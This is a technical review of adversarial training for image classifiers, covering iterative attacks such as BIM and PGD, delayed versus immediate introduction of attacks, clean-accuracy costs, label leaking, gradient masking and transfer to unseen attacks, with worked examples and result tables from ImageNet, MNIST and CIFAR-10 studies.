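# Adversarial training with iterative attacks: when to introduce them, what they cost in clean accuracy, and whether robustness carries to new attacks

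## Iterative attacks and how models are trained on them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A good one labels nearly every ordinary picture correctly but can fail on a copy in which somebody has changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a defence against this. The developer makes similarly tampered pictures during training and teaches the network to give them their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that the network usually loses some accuracy on untampered pictures and that making the tampered ones takes a lot of computation.

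The tampered pictures can come from a quick method that changes the picture once, or from an iterative method that changes it in many small steps. Training on the iterative kind generally takes more computation and protects the network better. Experiments since 2016 have given conflicting results about when in training to introduce such pictures. They also have not settled how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary pictures, or whether a network trained against one attack resists others.

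### Examples, budgets and accuracies

A clean example is a picture that no attacker has changed. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to try to make a model err. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, use the term for the output of any procedure designed to find the worst small change, whether or not the model then gets the picture wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use it only for changes that do fool the model. The broader definition suits training, where many of the attacked pictures are ones the network already classifies correctly.

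The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). In most of the experiments, ε is the most that any single pixel value may move, called an ℓ∞ limit. A colour picture stores three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, so a budget of ε = 8 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. Some researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which turns the same budget into 8/255, or about 0.031, so it is worth checking which scale is in use. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a common budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

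The budget is part of the threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how its output responds to each pixel, but in a black-box attack the attacker lacks the parameters. Definitions vary in the details. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, and NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) allows a black-box attacker to see only the model's outputs. Attackers without the parameters commonly use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and submit the results to the target. This often works because separately trained networks tend to make mistakes on the same adversarial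 examples.

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% against a 20-step attack. An adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.25% and a robust accuracy of 45.84% against the same attack. The 45.84% is an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack may succeed on some of the photographs where this one failed.

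### One step or many

Training and attacks both change the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, θ. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image, x. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient.

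Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. With y for the correct label, the attacked picture is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it further. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the method to work, and that this also explains why tiny changes suffice. In a linear unit with n weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with the sign matched to its weight, shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε.

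FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean picture, and then goes as far as the budget allows. Where the loss curves, the gradient at the start can be a poor guide to the far end of the move. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore introduced the basic iterative method, or BIM, which takes short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

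x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts from the clean image and moves each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. The next step starts from the result. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, which gives five steps for ε = 4 and ten for ε = 8. This rule of thumb lets the attack reach the edge of the allowed range while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

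A picture with only two pixels is enough to see the difference. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, with ε = 4 and α = 1, and let the loss, measured from its value on the clean picture, be

L = 6a − a² + ab − b

The gradient for a is 6 − 2a + b, and the gradient for b is a − 1. At the clean picture, (0, 0), these equal 6 and −1. FGSM accordingly raises a by 4, lowers b by 4, and lands on (4, −4). There L = 24 − 16 − 16 + 4 = −4, which is below the starting value of 0, so the attack has made the network's error smaller. BIM takes a different route:

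| Step | (a, b) | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | (4, 2) | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | (4, 3) | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 7 | (4, 4) | 2 | 3 | 20 |

The first BIM step is in the same direction as FGSM's but smaller. The gradient for b is negative while a is below 1, zero when a equals 1 (so b stays put for a step), and positive after that. Once a exceeds 1, lowering b reduces the loss, so BIM starts to raise b instead. FGSM has already moved b the full budget in the wrong direction. Five steps, the number that the rule of thumb gives for this budget, bring BIM to (4, 2), where L = 14. Two more bring it to (4, 4), where L = 20, the highest value within the budget. On the seventh step, the gradient would carry a to 5, but clipping returns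 it to 4.

This loss is an extreme case, since FGSM usually does some damage. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes, using a network trained without adversarial examples. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, then did little more harm until ε reached 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48.

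Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM started from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean picture. "Projection" is the general word for what clipping does, and the "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. Papers use the names BIM and PGD differently. Croce and Hein also call the attack PGD when it starts from the clean picture, and the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) implements BIM as PGD with the random start switched off.

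The result of PGD can depend on where it starts. In the two-pixel picture, PGD from (2, 3) reaches the maximum at (4, 4) in two steps. From (−4, −4), it climbs to (1, −4), where both gradients are zero, and stays there with a loss of 5. Attackers therefore often run PGD several times from different random points, called restarts, and keep the most damaging result.

### Training on attacked pictures

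Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes the threat model allows, δ is one such change, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change with the highest loss for each picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds parameters that make the average of those worst losses small. If the worst loss for a picture is small enough, no attack that stays within S can fool the network on that picture, including attacks not yet invented.

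Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer runs an attack for a few steps and treats the result as the maximum. The quality of this approximation depends on the attack. In the two-pixel picture, FGSM would give the training step a point with loss −4 when the true worst case is 20, and the corner at (4, 4) would stay undefended. The same problem occurs at full scale. Shafahi and colleagues note that networks trained on one-step attacks resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to PGD.

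Solving the outer problem involves a second approximation. Mądry and colleagues compute the gradient for the parameters at the attacked picture, treating that picture as fixed, and justify this with Danskin's theorem. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since the networks are not smooth functions and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Their evidence for the approach is that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

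For each update, the developer takes a batch of pictures, runs T attack steps on them against the network's current parameters, and uses the attacked batch to adjust those parameters. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much computation as adjusting the parameters. By Shafahi and colleagues' count, an update therefore takes T + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the pass that adjusts the parameters and calls the method T times slower.

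Measured training times are somewhat lower than T + 1 times that of ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for training with seven PGD steps, a factor of 6.9 instead of 8. Their faster method uses each backward pass to update both the parameters and the attack, and trains on the same batch several times in a row. It took about 785 minutes and gave comparable robustness.

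Saving compute is one reason to consider a delay, an initial period of training on clean examples only. If a fraction d of the updates is clean and each of the others uses T attack steps, the whole run takes roughly 1 + (1 − d)T times as much compute as ordinary training. With seven attack steps, a delay lasting half the run reduces this factor from 8 to 4.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network ends up equally robust.

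Once adversarial training begins, the developer has to choose what goes into each batch. Mądry and colleagues replace every clean picture with its attacked version. Goodfellow and colleagues used both, averaging the loss on each picture's clean and FGSM versions. They tried no other weighting because this first guess worked well enough. On MNIST, adversarial training cut one kind of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it also slightly lowered the error rate on clean pictures.

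The ImageNet study by Kurakin and colleagues included the first large trial of BIM examples in training. In each batch of 32 pictures, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and left the other 16 clean, so no picture appeared in both forms. They gave each attacked picture a weight of 0.3, against 1 for a clean one, so the attacked half of the batch carried only 23% of the total weight. Two experiments that both report mixed training can therefore differ a good deal in how strongly they train the network for robustness.

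The developer can also introduce the attacks suddenly or gradually. Kurakin and colleagues used a hard switch, training on clean examples alone for the first N updates and then on mixed batches with attacks at full strength. The time of the change, called the switch point, is usually given in epochs, or passes through the training set. The alternative is a ramp, in which the attack budget grows during training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) defines the budget at epoch t as a scheduled proportion of the target budget. If the budget rises linearly from 0 to a target of 8 over ten epochs, the network trains against changes of up to 4 at the fifth epoch. A hard switch is the limiting case in which the proportion jumps from 0 to 1. The two designs still test different things, because delaying a hard switch changes when the network first trains on attacks, whereas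 a ramp also changes how strong those attacks are.

### Four meanings of "new attack"

Researchers often report that a network resists, or fails to resist, attacks it was not trained on. This can mean any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

An attack is new in the mildest sense when the tester reruns the attack used in training against the finished model. For example, the developer trains with seven-step PGD, and the tester then applies seven-step PGD to the test pictures. The method is the same, but the adversarial examples are new because the tester computes them against the final parameters and on pictures not used in training. A test should include at least this kind of attack. It is more demanding than replaying examples stored from an earlier model, since those exploit the earlier model's weaknesses.

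The tester can also strengthen the same method by adding steps or restarts. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD with ε = 8. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, where they trained with forty steps, an attack with a hundred steps and twenty restarts lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. More steps do not always make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a test with many steps can still overestimate robustness.

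A different algorithm under the same budget is a harder test of the defence, because a network can defeat PGD without being robust. Suppose the network assigns the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause it without changing any classification.

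Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with this problem in mind. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and, at fixed checkpoints, halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the standard loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third white-box attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth attack, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the scores the network returns.

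AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, so the combined robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest individual one. When Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that it remains a popular benchmark. Transfer attacks from a substitute network are also new to the model in this sense, though often much weaker. The CIFAR-10 network that was 50.0% accurate against white-box seven-step PGD was 64.2% accurate when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy.

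All three of these senses keep the same set S of allowed changes. If training had actually solved the inner maximisation, a rerun, a stronger run and a different algorithm would all fail, so testing them helps show how close the approximation came. The remaining sense of "new attack" is a kind of change that S does not contain. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) makes the same distinction between new attacks within a threat model and new threat models, and Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, call attacks that the network did not encounter in training "unforeseen".

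The attacker might, for instance, rotate the picture, or use a budget that limits the total change instead of the change to each pixel. An ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ2 budget caps the square root of the sum of their squares. Turning one pixel value from 0 to 255 is a small change by either measure, just 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but it is more than thirty times an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Training within the ℓ∞ budget never includes such a picture, and the min-max objective gives no guarantee about it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, add that defences built for one kind of change sometimes make a model more vulnerable to another.

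## ImageNet in 2016: iterative training fails and a delay changes little

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet and tested the effect of starting the attacks late. They also tried training on iterative attacks but saw no benefit. The accuracies they published are for networks trained on one-step attacks, so these results bear only indirectly on training with the iterative attack BIM.

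### The training recipe

The network was Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time. Fifty machines trained it together, each on a batch of 32 images, so every update used 1,600 images. Accuracy peaked after 130,000 to 150,000 updates and could then fall by a fraction of a percent, so most runs stopped at around 150,000. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) give this training length as 187 epochs in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

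Each batch held k attacked pictures and m − k clean ones, and the loss combined the two groups:

Loss = [ Σ over clean pictures of L(x, y) + λ · Σ over attacked pictures of L(x′, y) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Here m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so the attacked pictures get the 23% of the weight mentioned earlier. This loss has two settings, so the developer can change how many pictures the attack replaces without changing how much each of them counts. Goodfellow and colleagues could adjust only the balance between the clean and attacked losses. If the attack replaces the whole batch, λ cancels out.

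Kurakin and colleagues tried several values of k, the number of attacked images in each batch of 32, and chose 16. With four, accuracy against a one-step attack at ε = 8 rose from 27.8% to 69.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. With 16, accuracy against the attack reached 76.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%. Attacking all 32 did not improve robustness further (75.9%) and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%.

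The attack they settled on for training was a relative of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, the one-step least-likely attack lowers the loss for y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Repeating this in small clipped steps gives an iterative least-likely attack, just as repeating FGSM gives BIM.

A network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to changes of that size, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε at random for every attacked picture. They drew it from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16. Small values are therefore the most common. The average ε is about 5.8, and only a little over a quarter of the values are above 8.

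### The delay test

The delay test compared networks trained only on clean images for the first 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 updates and on mixed batches after that. The longest delay, about 50 epochs, is 27% of a 150,000-update run.

After 70,000 training updates, the delay changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The longer delays reduced robust accuracy by up to 4 points against attacks with large budgets. The 10,000-update delay caused no statistically significant change, and Kurakin and colleagues used it in their other experiments for convenience, since they could start many runs from one partly trained network.

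They describe the test in one paragraph of their paper, with no table, and do not say which attack they used. The test also varied more than the starting time. If all four networks trained for the same total number of updates, the one with the longest delay had 110,000 updates on mixed batches, compared with 150,000 for the one with no delay. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was also falling. Tramèr and colleagues describe a schedule that cut it by 6% every two epochs, which would leave it at about a fifth of its initial value after 50 epochs. A delayed network therefore began training on attacks when each update could change it less. Either difference could account for the lost 4 points. Large budgets were also rare in training, which may be why the drop appeared there first.

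The test provides little evidence about the effects of delaying BIM. Adversarial training lowered these networks' clean accuracy by less than a point in total, so a delay could improve it only slightly, whereas training on iterative attacks usually lowers it much more. If the tested networks were like the published ones, which had no resistance to BIM, the test also couldn't show whether a delay weakens that resistance. Experiments on CIFAR in 2020 did find a benefit from starting iterative attacks late.

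### What one-step training achieved

The table shows the share of pictures for which the network's first guess was right. "Ordinary" networks were trained only on clean pictures, and "adversarial" networks were trained on the one-step least-likely attack.

| Attack in the test | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
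| One-step least-likely | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The clean figures differ slightly between the attacks because the tests with iterative attacks used networks saved after 140,000 updates.

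The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against the attack it had trained on as on clean pictures, but its clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On MNIST, adversarial training had instead reduced the clean error rate, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. That helps where overfitting is the main problem, as it can be on a small dataset, but does harm on ImageNet, where networks already make many errors on the training pictures. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' results fits this account. They enlarged their MNIST network until it overfitted slightly, with an error rate of 1.14%, and adversarial training then reduced the error to 0.78% on average.

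BIM undid nearly all of the gain. At ε = 8 the adversarial network scored 23.5%, below the ordinary network's 26.4%. That gap means little, and neither network had any useful resistance to iterative attacks. The iterative least-likely attack, with the same budget and number of steps, left the ordinary network with 1.8% and the adversarial one with 3.0%.

Tramèr and colleagues later examined the same adversarially trained network to find out why. Training on a one-step attack can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become robust to all perturbations within the budget, or its loss can become so curved around each clean picture that a single step fails to find a harmful perturbation, as happened with FGSM in the two-pixel picture.

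To tell the two apart, they took a small random step away from the clean picture before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within a budget of about 16. The adversarial network's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 35.2%, while the ordinary network's fell only from 30.4% to 20.0%. An attack of two gradient steps left the adversarial network at 41.7%, so a random first step did more damage than one that followed the gradient. This is gradient masking. The adversarial network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, but they no longer pointed towards the damaging changes.

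### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with plain FGSM, it correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM examples at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean images. They attributed the higher accuracy on attacked images to an effect they named label leaking.

FGSM uses the correct label to choose whether to raise or lower each pixel value, so the pattern of changes depends partly on that label. The network is trained on these patterns together with the labels that produced them, so it can learn to classify the picture from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

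The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label. A network trained and tested on the one-step least-likely attack was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that use the network's top prediction in place of the true label. They also re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed among its other errors.

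Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks too, even though BIM uses the true label. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of perturbations that iterative attacks produce. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by either +ε or −ε. With ε = 8 and steps of 1, BIM can change a value by anything from −8 to +8, and each step depends on the result of the earlier ones. A regular pattern would be much harder for a network to detect.

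They did not test this explanation, but later work on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that a network can use the attack to identify the label. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a network on one-step attacks until it classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly but only 75.9% of clean pictures and 0.1% of PGD examples. *Fast is better than free* had named this sudden loss of resistance to PGD catastrophic overfitting. He and colleagues then gave each picture a random label and ran FGSM with that label in place of the true one. A network that classified by the picture's content would match the random label at most 10% of the time. A network trained with ε = 16 matched it more than 90% of the time, though one trained with ε = 8 did so only about 40% of the time.

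He et al. found the same collapse in multi-step training when the attack used few steps or large steps. BIM's protection against label leaking therefore depends on the number and size of its steps, and a two- or three-step attack chosen to save compute may not provide it.

### Do the attacks transfer?

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples made on one network fool another. They used four networks trained only on clean images: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting parameters, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. For each pair, they attacked 1,000 images on one network with ε = 16, kept those it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after, and counted how many also fooled the other network.

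| Attack | Transfer rate between different networks |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% |
| BIM | 30–46% |
| Iterative least-likely | 9–15% |

The attacks that transferred less well were better at fooling the network they were made on. The iterative least-likely attack transferred worst but fooled its source network more than 99% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of one network.

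The gap between FGSM and BIM depends heavily on how transfer is measured. A transfer rate counts only the images that fooled the source model, and FGSM fools it less often than BIM does. When Kurakin and colleagues tested all 1,000 attacked images, including those that had failed on the source model, the second copy of Inception v3 misclassified 52% of the FGSM examples made on the first copy and 51% of the BIM examples. The gap was larger in top-5 error, at 28% for FGSM and 17% for BIM. This measure counts an error only when the correct label is not among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

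Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the low transfer rates that a network trained on one-step attacks has some indirect protection, because the iterative attacks that defeat it require its parameters and the attacks that transfer well are the one-step kind it has trained on. Tramèr and colleagues found less protection than this reasoning predicts. The network that was 73.4% accurate against a white-box one-step attack was only 59.2% accurate against the most damaging attack made on other networks. The corresponding figure for an ordinary Inception v3 was 48.8%. One-step training had helped, but the white-box score greatly overstated the network's robustness because the masked gradients hampered only attackers who used them.

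Later studies disagree about whether iterative attacks transfer badly in general. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, with ten-step attacks made on a ResNet-50 network. FGSM fooled another network, VGG-16, on 54.6% of pictures, and the iterative version fooled it on 36.5%. Adding momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps, raised the iterative attack's success rate to 57.9%.

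Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found that with enough steps even the plain iterative attack transfers better than FGSM. They attribute part of its usually weaker transfer to its smaller total change, since it reverses direction on some pixels and so does not use its whole budget. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, instead found that transfer got worse as the number of steps rose from one to twenty. Step size may explain the difference. The 2022 experiments held it fixed, so extra steps allowed a larger total change. The 2024 paper treats FGSM as the one-step case, which implies that the steps became smaller as their number grew.

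### Training on iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues described their attempt to train on iterative attacks in only a few sentences. They were "unable to gain any benefits out of it." The training took a lot of compute, the networks did not become robust, and clean accuracy dropped significantly. They gave no numbers for these runs and did not specify the attack or its number of steps. They guessed that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

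They had some evidence that the size of the network affects the results. Adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 reduced the clean accuracy lost to one-step training from 0.8 points to 0.6 and raised accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 8 from 74.5% to 75.6%. In a more controlled test, they kept the architecture fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. A filter is a small pattern detector that a layer applies across the whole picture, so ρ sets the width of the network. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

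Wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. Among ordinary networks, those of medium width had the best ratio. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio against one-step attacks rose steadily with width and came close to 1 at twice the normal width. The ratio against iterative attacks usually rose with width too, but it did not come close to 1 for any network.

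All of the adversarially trained networks in this comparison were trained on the one-step attack, so the experiment shows that width helps one-step training but doesn't test whether iterative training would have succeeded with a wider network. Within a year, Mądry and colleagues had made iterative training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger networks did help.

Progress on ImageNet took longer. Two of the original three researchers returned to it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). They noted that the 2016 attempt had used BIM without a random start. This time they trained Inception v3 on PGD, still with mixed batches. The network's accuracy against the worst of a set of attacks with budgets up to 16 was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the one-step network of 2016, so the missing random start can explain only a small part of the failure.

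Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that including clean pictures in the batch had a much larger effect. They trained the 152-layer network ResNet-152 on 30-step PGD with ε = 16 and tested it with a 2,000-step attack. Training on both clean and attacked versions of each picture gave a robust accuracy of 20.9%, while training on the attacked versions alone gave 39.2%. They traced the gap to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread across the batch. Clean and attacked pictures produce different averages, so a shared average suits neither group. When they kept separate statistics for the two groups, mixed training reached 38.3%.

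Mixed training left models even less robust when the training attacks were weak. With five PGD steps instead of 30, the model trained on mixed batches had almost no robustness, while the model trained only on attacked pictures lost just 3.3 points. The 2016 recipe was similar in both respects, since Kurakin and colleagues had recommended batch normalisation with mixed batches, and their rule for the number of steps gives about seven at their average budget. But Xie and Yuille also report that mixed batches did no such harm at ε = 8, and most of the 2016 budgets were smaller. Their diagnosis is a plausible explanation for the 2016 failure, but it has not been established.

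They also found some support for the guess about size. Going from 152 layers to 338 added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and the gains continued up to 638 layers. These gains are modest compared with the 18.3 points from removing the clean images at a fixed size.

Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 had a clean accuracy of 78.9% after ordinary training and 62.3% after training on attacked pictures alone, a much larger drop than the 0.8 points of 2016. Newer networks have improved on both clean and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust ImageNet models with clean accuracies of 50% to 84% and robust accuracies of 26% to 64% under AutoAttack, at the smaller budget of ε = 4.

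## MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2017: iterative training works with larger networks

In June 2017, seven months after the failed ImageNet attempt, Mądry and colleagues reported that training on an iterative attack made networks robust to that attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained their networks on attacked pictures from the first update. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, call this recipe the de facto standard for adversarial training.

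### What differed from the ImageNet attempt

MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much easier datasets, with images only about 30 pixels across and ten classes instead of a thousand. Each attack step also takes less computation on small images. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. The 2016 rule of thumb gives ten steps for a budget of 8, but the steps here were twice as large, so a pixel value could move a total of 14 instead of 10.

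They attacked every picture in the batch, whereas attacked pictures had only 23% of the weight in 2016. They started each attack from a random point, and because they drew a new point each time a picture came up again, they saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch. They also trained networks of several sizes.

Because all of this changed at once, we cannot tell from their success which change mattered. Later experiments give evidence about two of the changes. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures, using seven steps of size 2 as before. The network trained on BIM, which has no random start, reached 80.83% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.77% against 20-step BIM. With a random start, the figures were 81.08% and 46.73%.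 On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the random start lowered accuracy against BIM from 69.71% to 64.59%.

Iterative training can therefore work on CIFAR-10 with mixed batches and no random start. This fits Xie and Yuille's finding that mixed batches did no harm on ImageNet at ε = 8. The remaining possible reasons for the 2016 failure are the harder dataset, the low weight on attacked pictures and the size of the network.

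### Why the gradient at the attacked picture is useful

To train a robust network, the developer needs to know how the worst-case loss for each picture, φ(θ), changes with the parameters θ. The difficulty is that adjusting θ can also change which δ is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the developer can ignore this. If a single change δ* gives the highest loss, then

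∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The attacked picture can be treated as fixed when adjusting θ. A tiny adjustment may slightly shift the worst-case change to the picture, but the extra loss from that shift is negligible compared with the direct effect of adjusting θ.

The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the parameters. The networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are harmless in practice because training will almost never land exactly on one.

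The theorem also assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD may stop at a lower peak. Mądry and colleagues reply that this peak is the true maximum within some smaller region of the budget, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker because the loss could rise elsewhere in the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the gradient can be zero at a point that is not the maximum, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

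Ties cause a further problem. Mądry and colleagues state that if several changes share the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them will do. Their proof shows that a step along this gradient raises the worst-case loss. It does not follow that a step the other way lowers it, because another of the tied changes may become the worst. Take a network with two parameters, a and b, and an attacker with two possible changes, which give losses of

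L₁ = 1 + 2a + b

L₂ = 1 − a + b

At a = b = 0, both losses equal 1. The gradient of L₁ is (2, 1), so a small update against it might move the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers L₁ to 0.5 but raises L₂ to 1.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving to (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes the same problem and describes Danskin's Descent Direction, a 2023 method that avoids it by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples.

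In practice, updates from a single attacked picture worked well enough. By the end of training, the MNIST network and the larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 100% of their training pictures under PGD.

### Small and wide networks

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network (ResNet) with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters. They trained each network on clean images, on FGSM examples and on seven-step PGD examples, using ε = 8 for both attacks.

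| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
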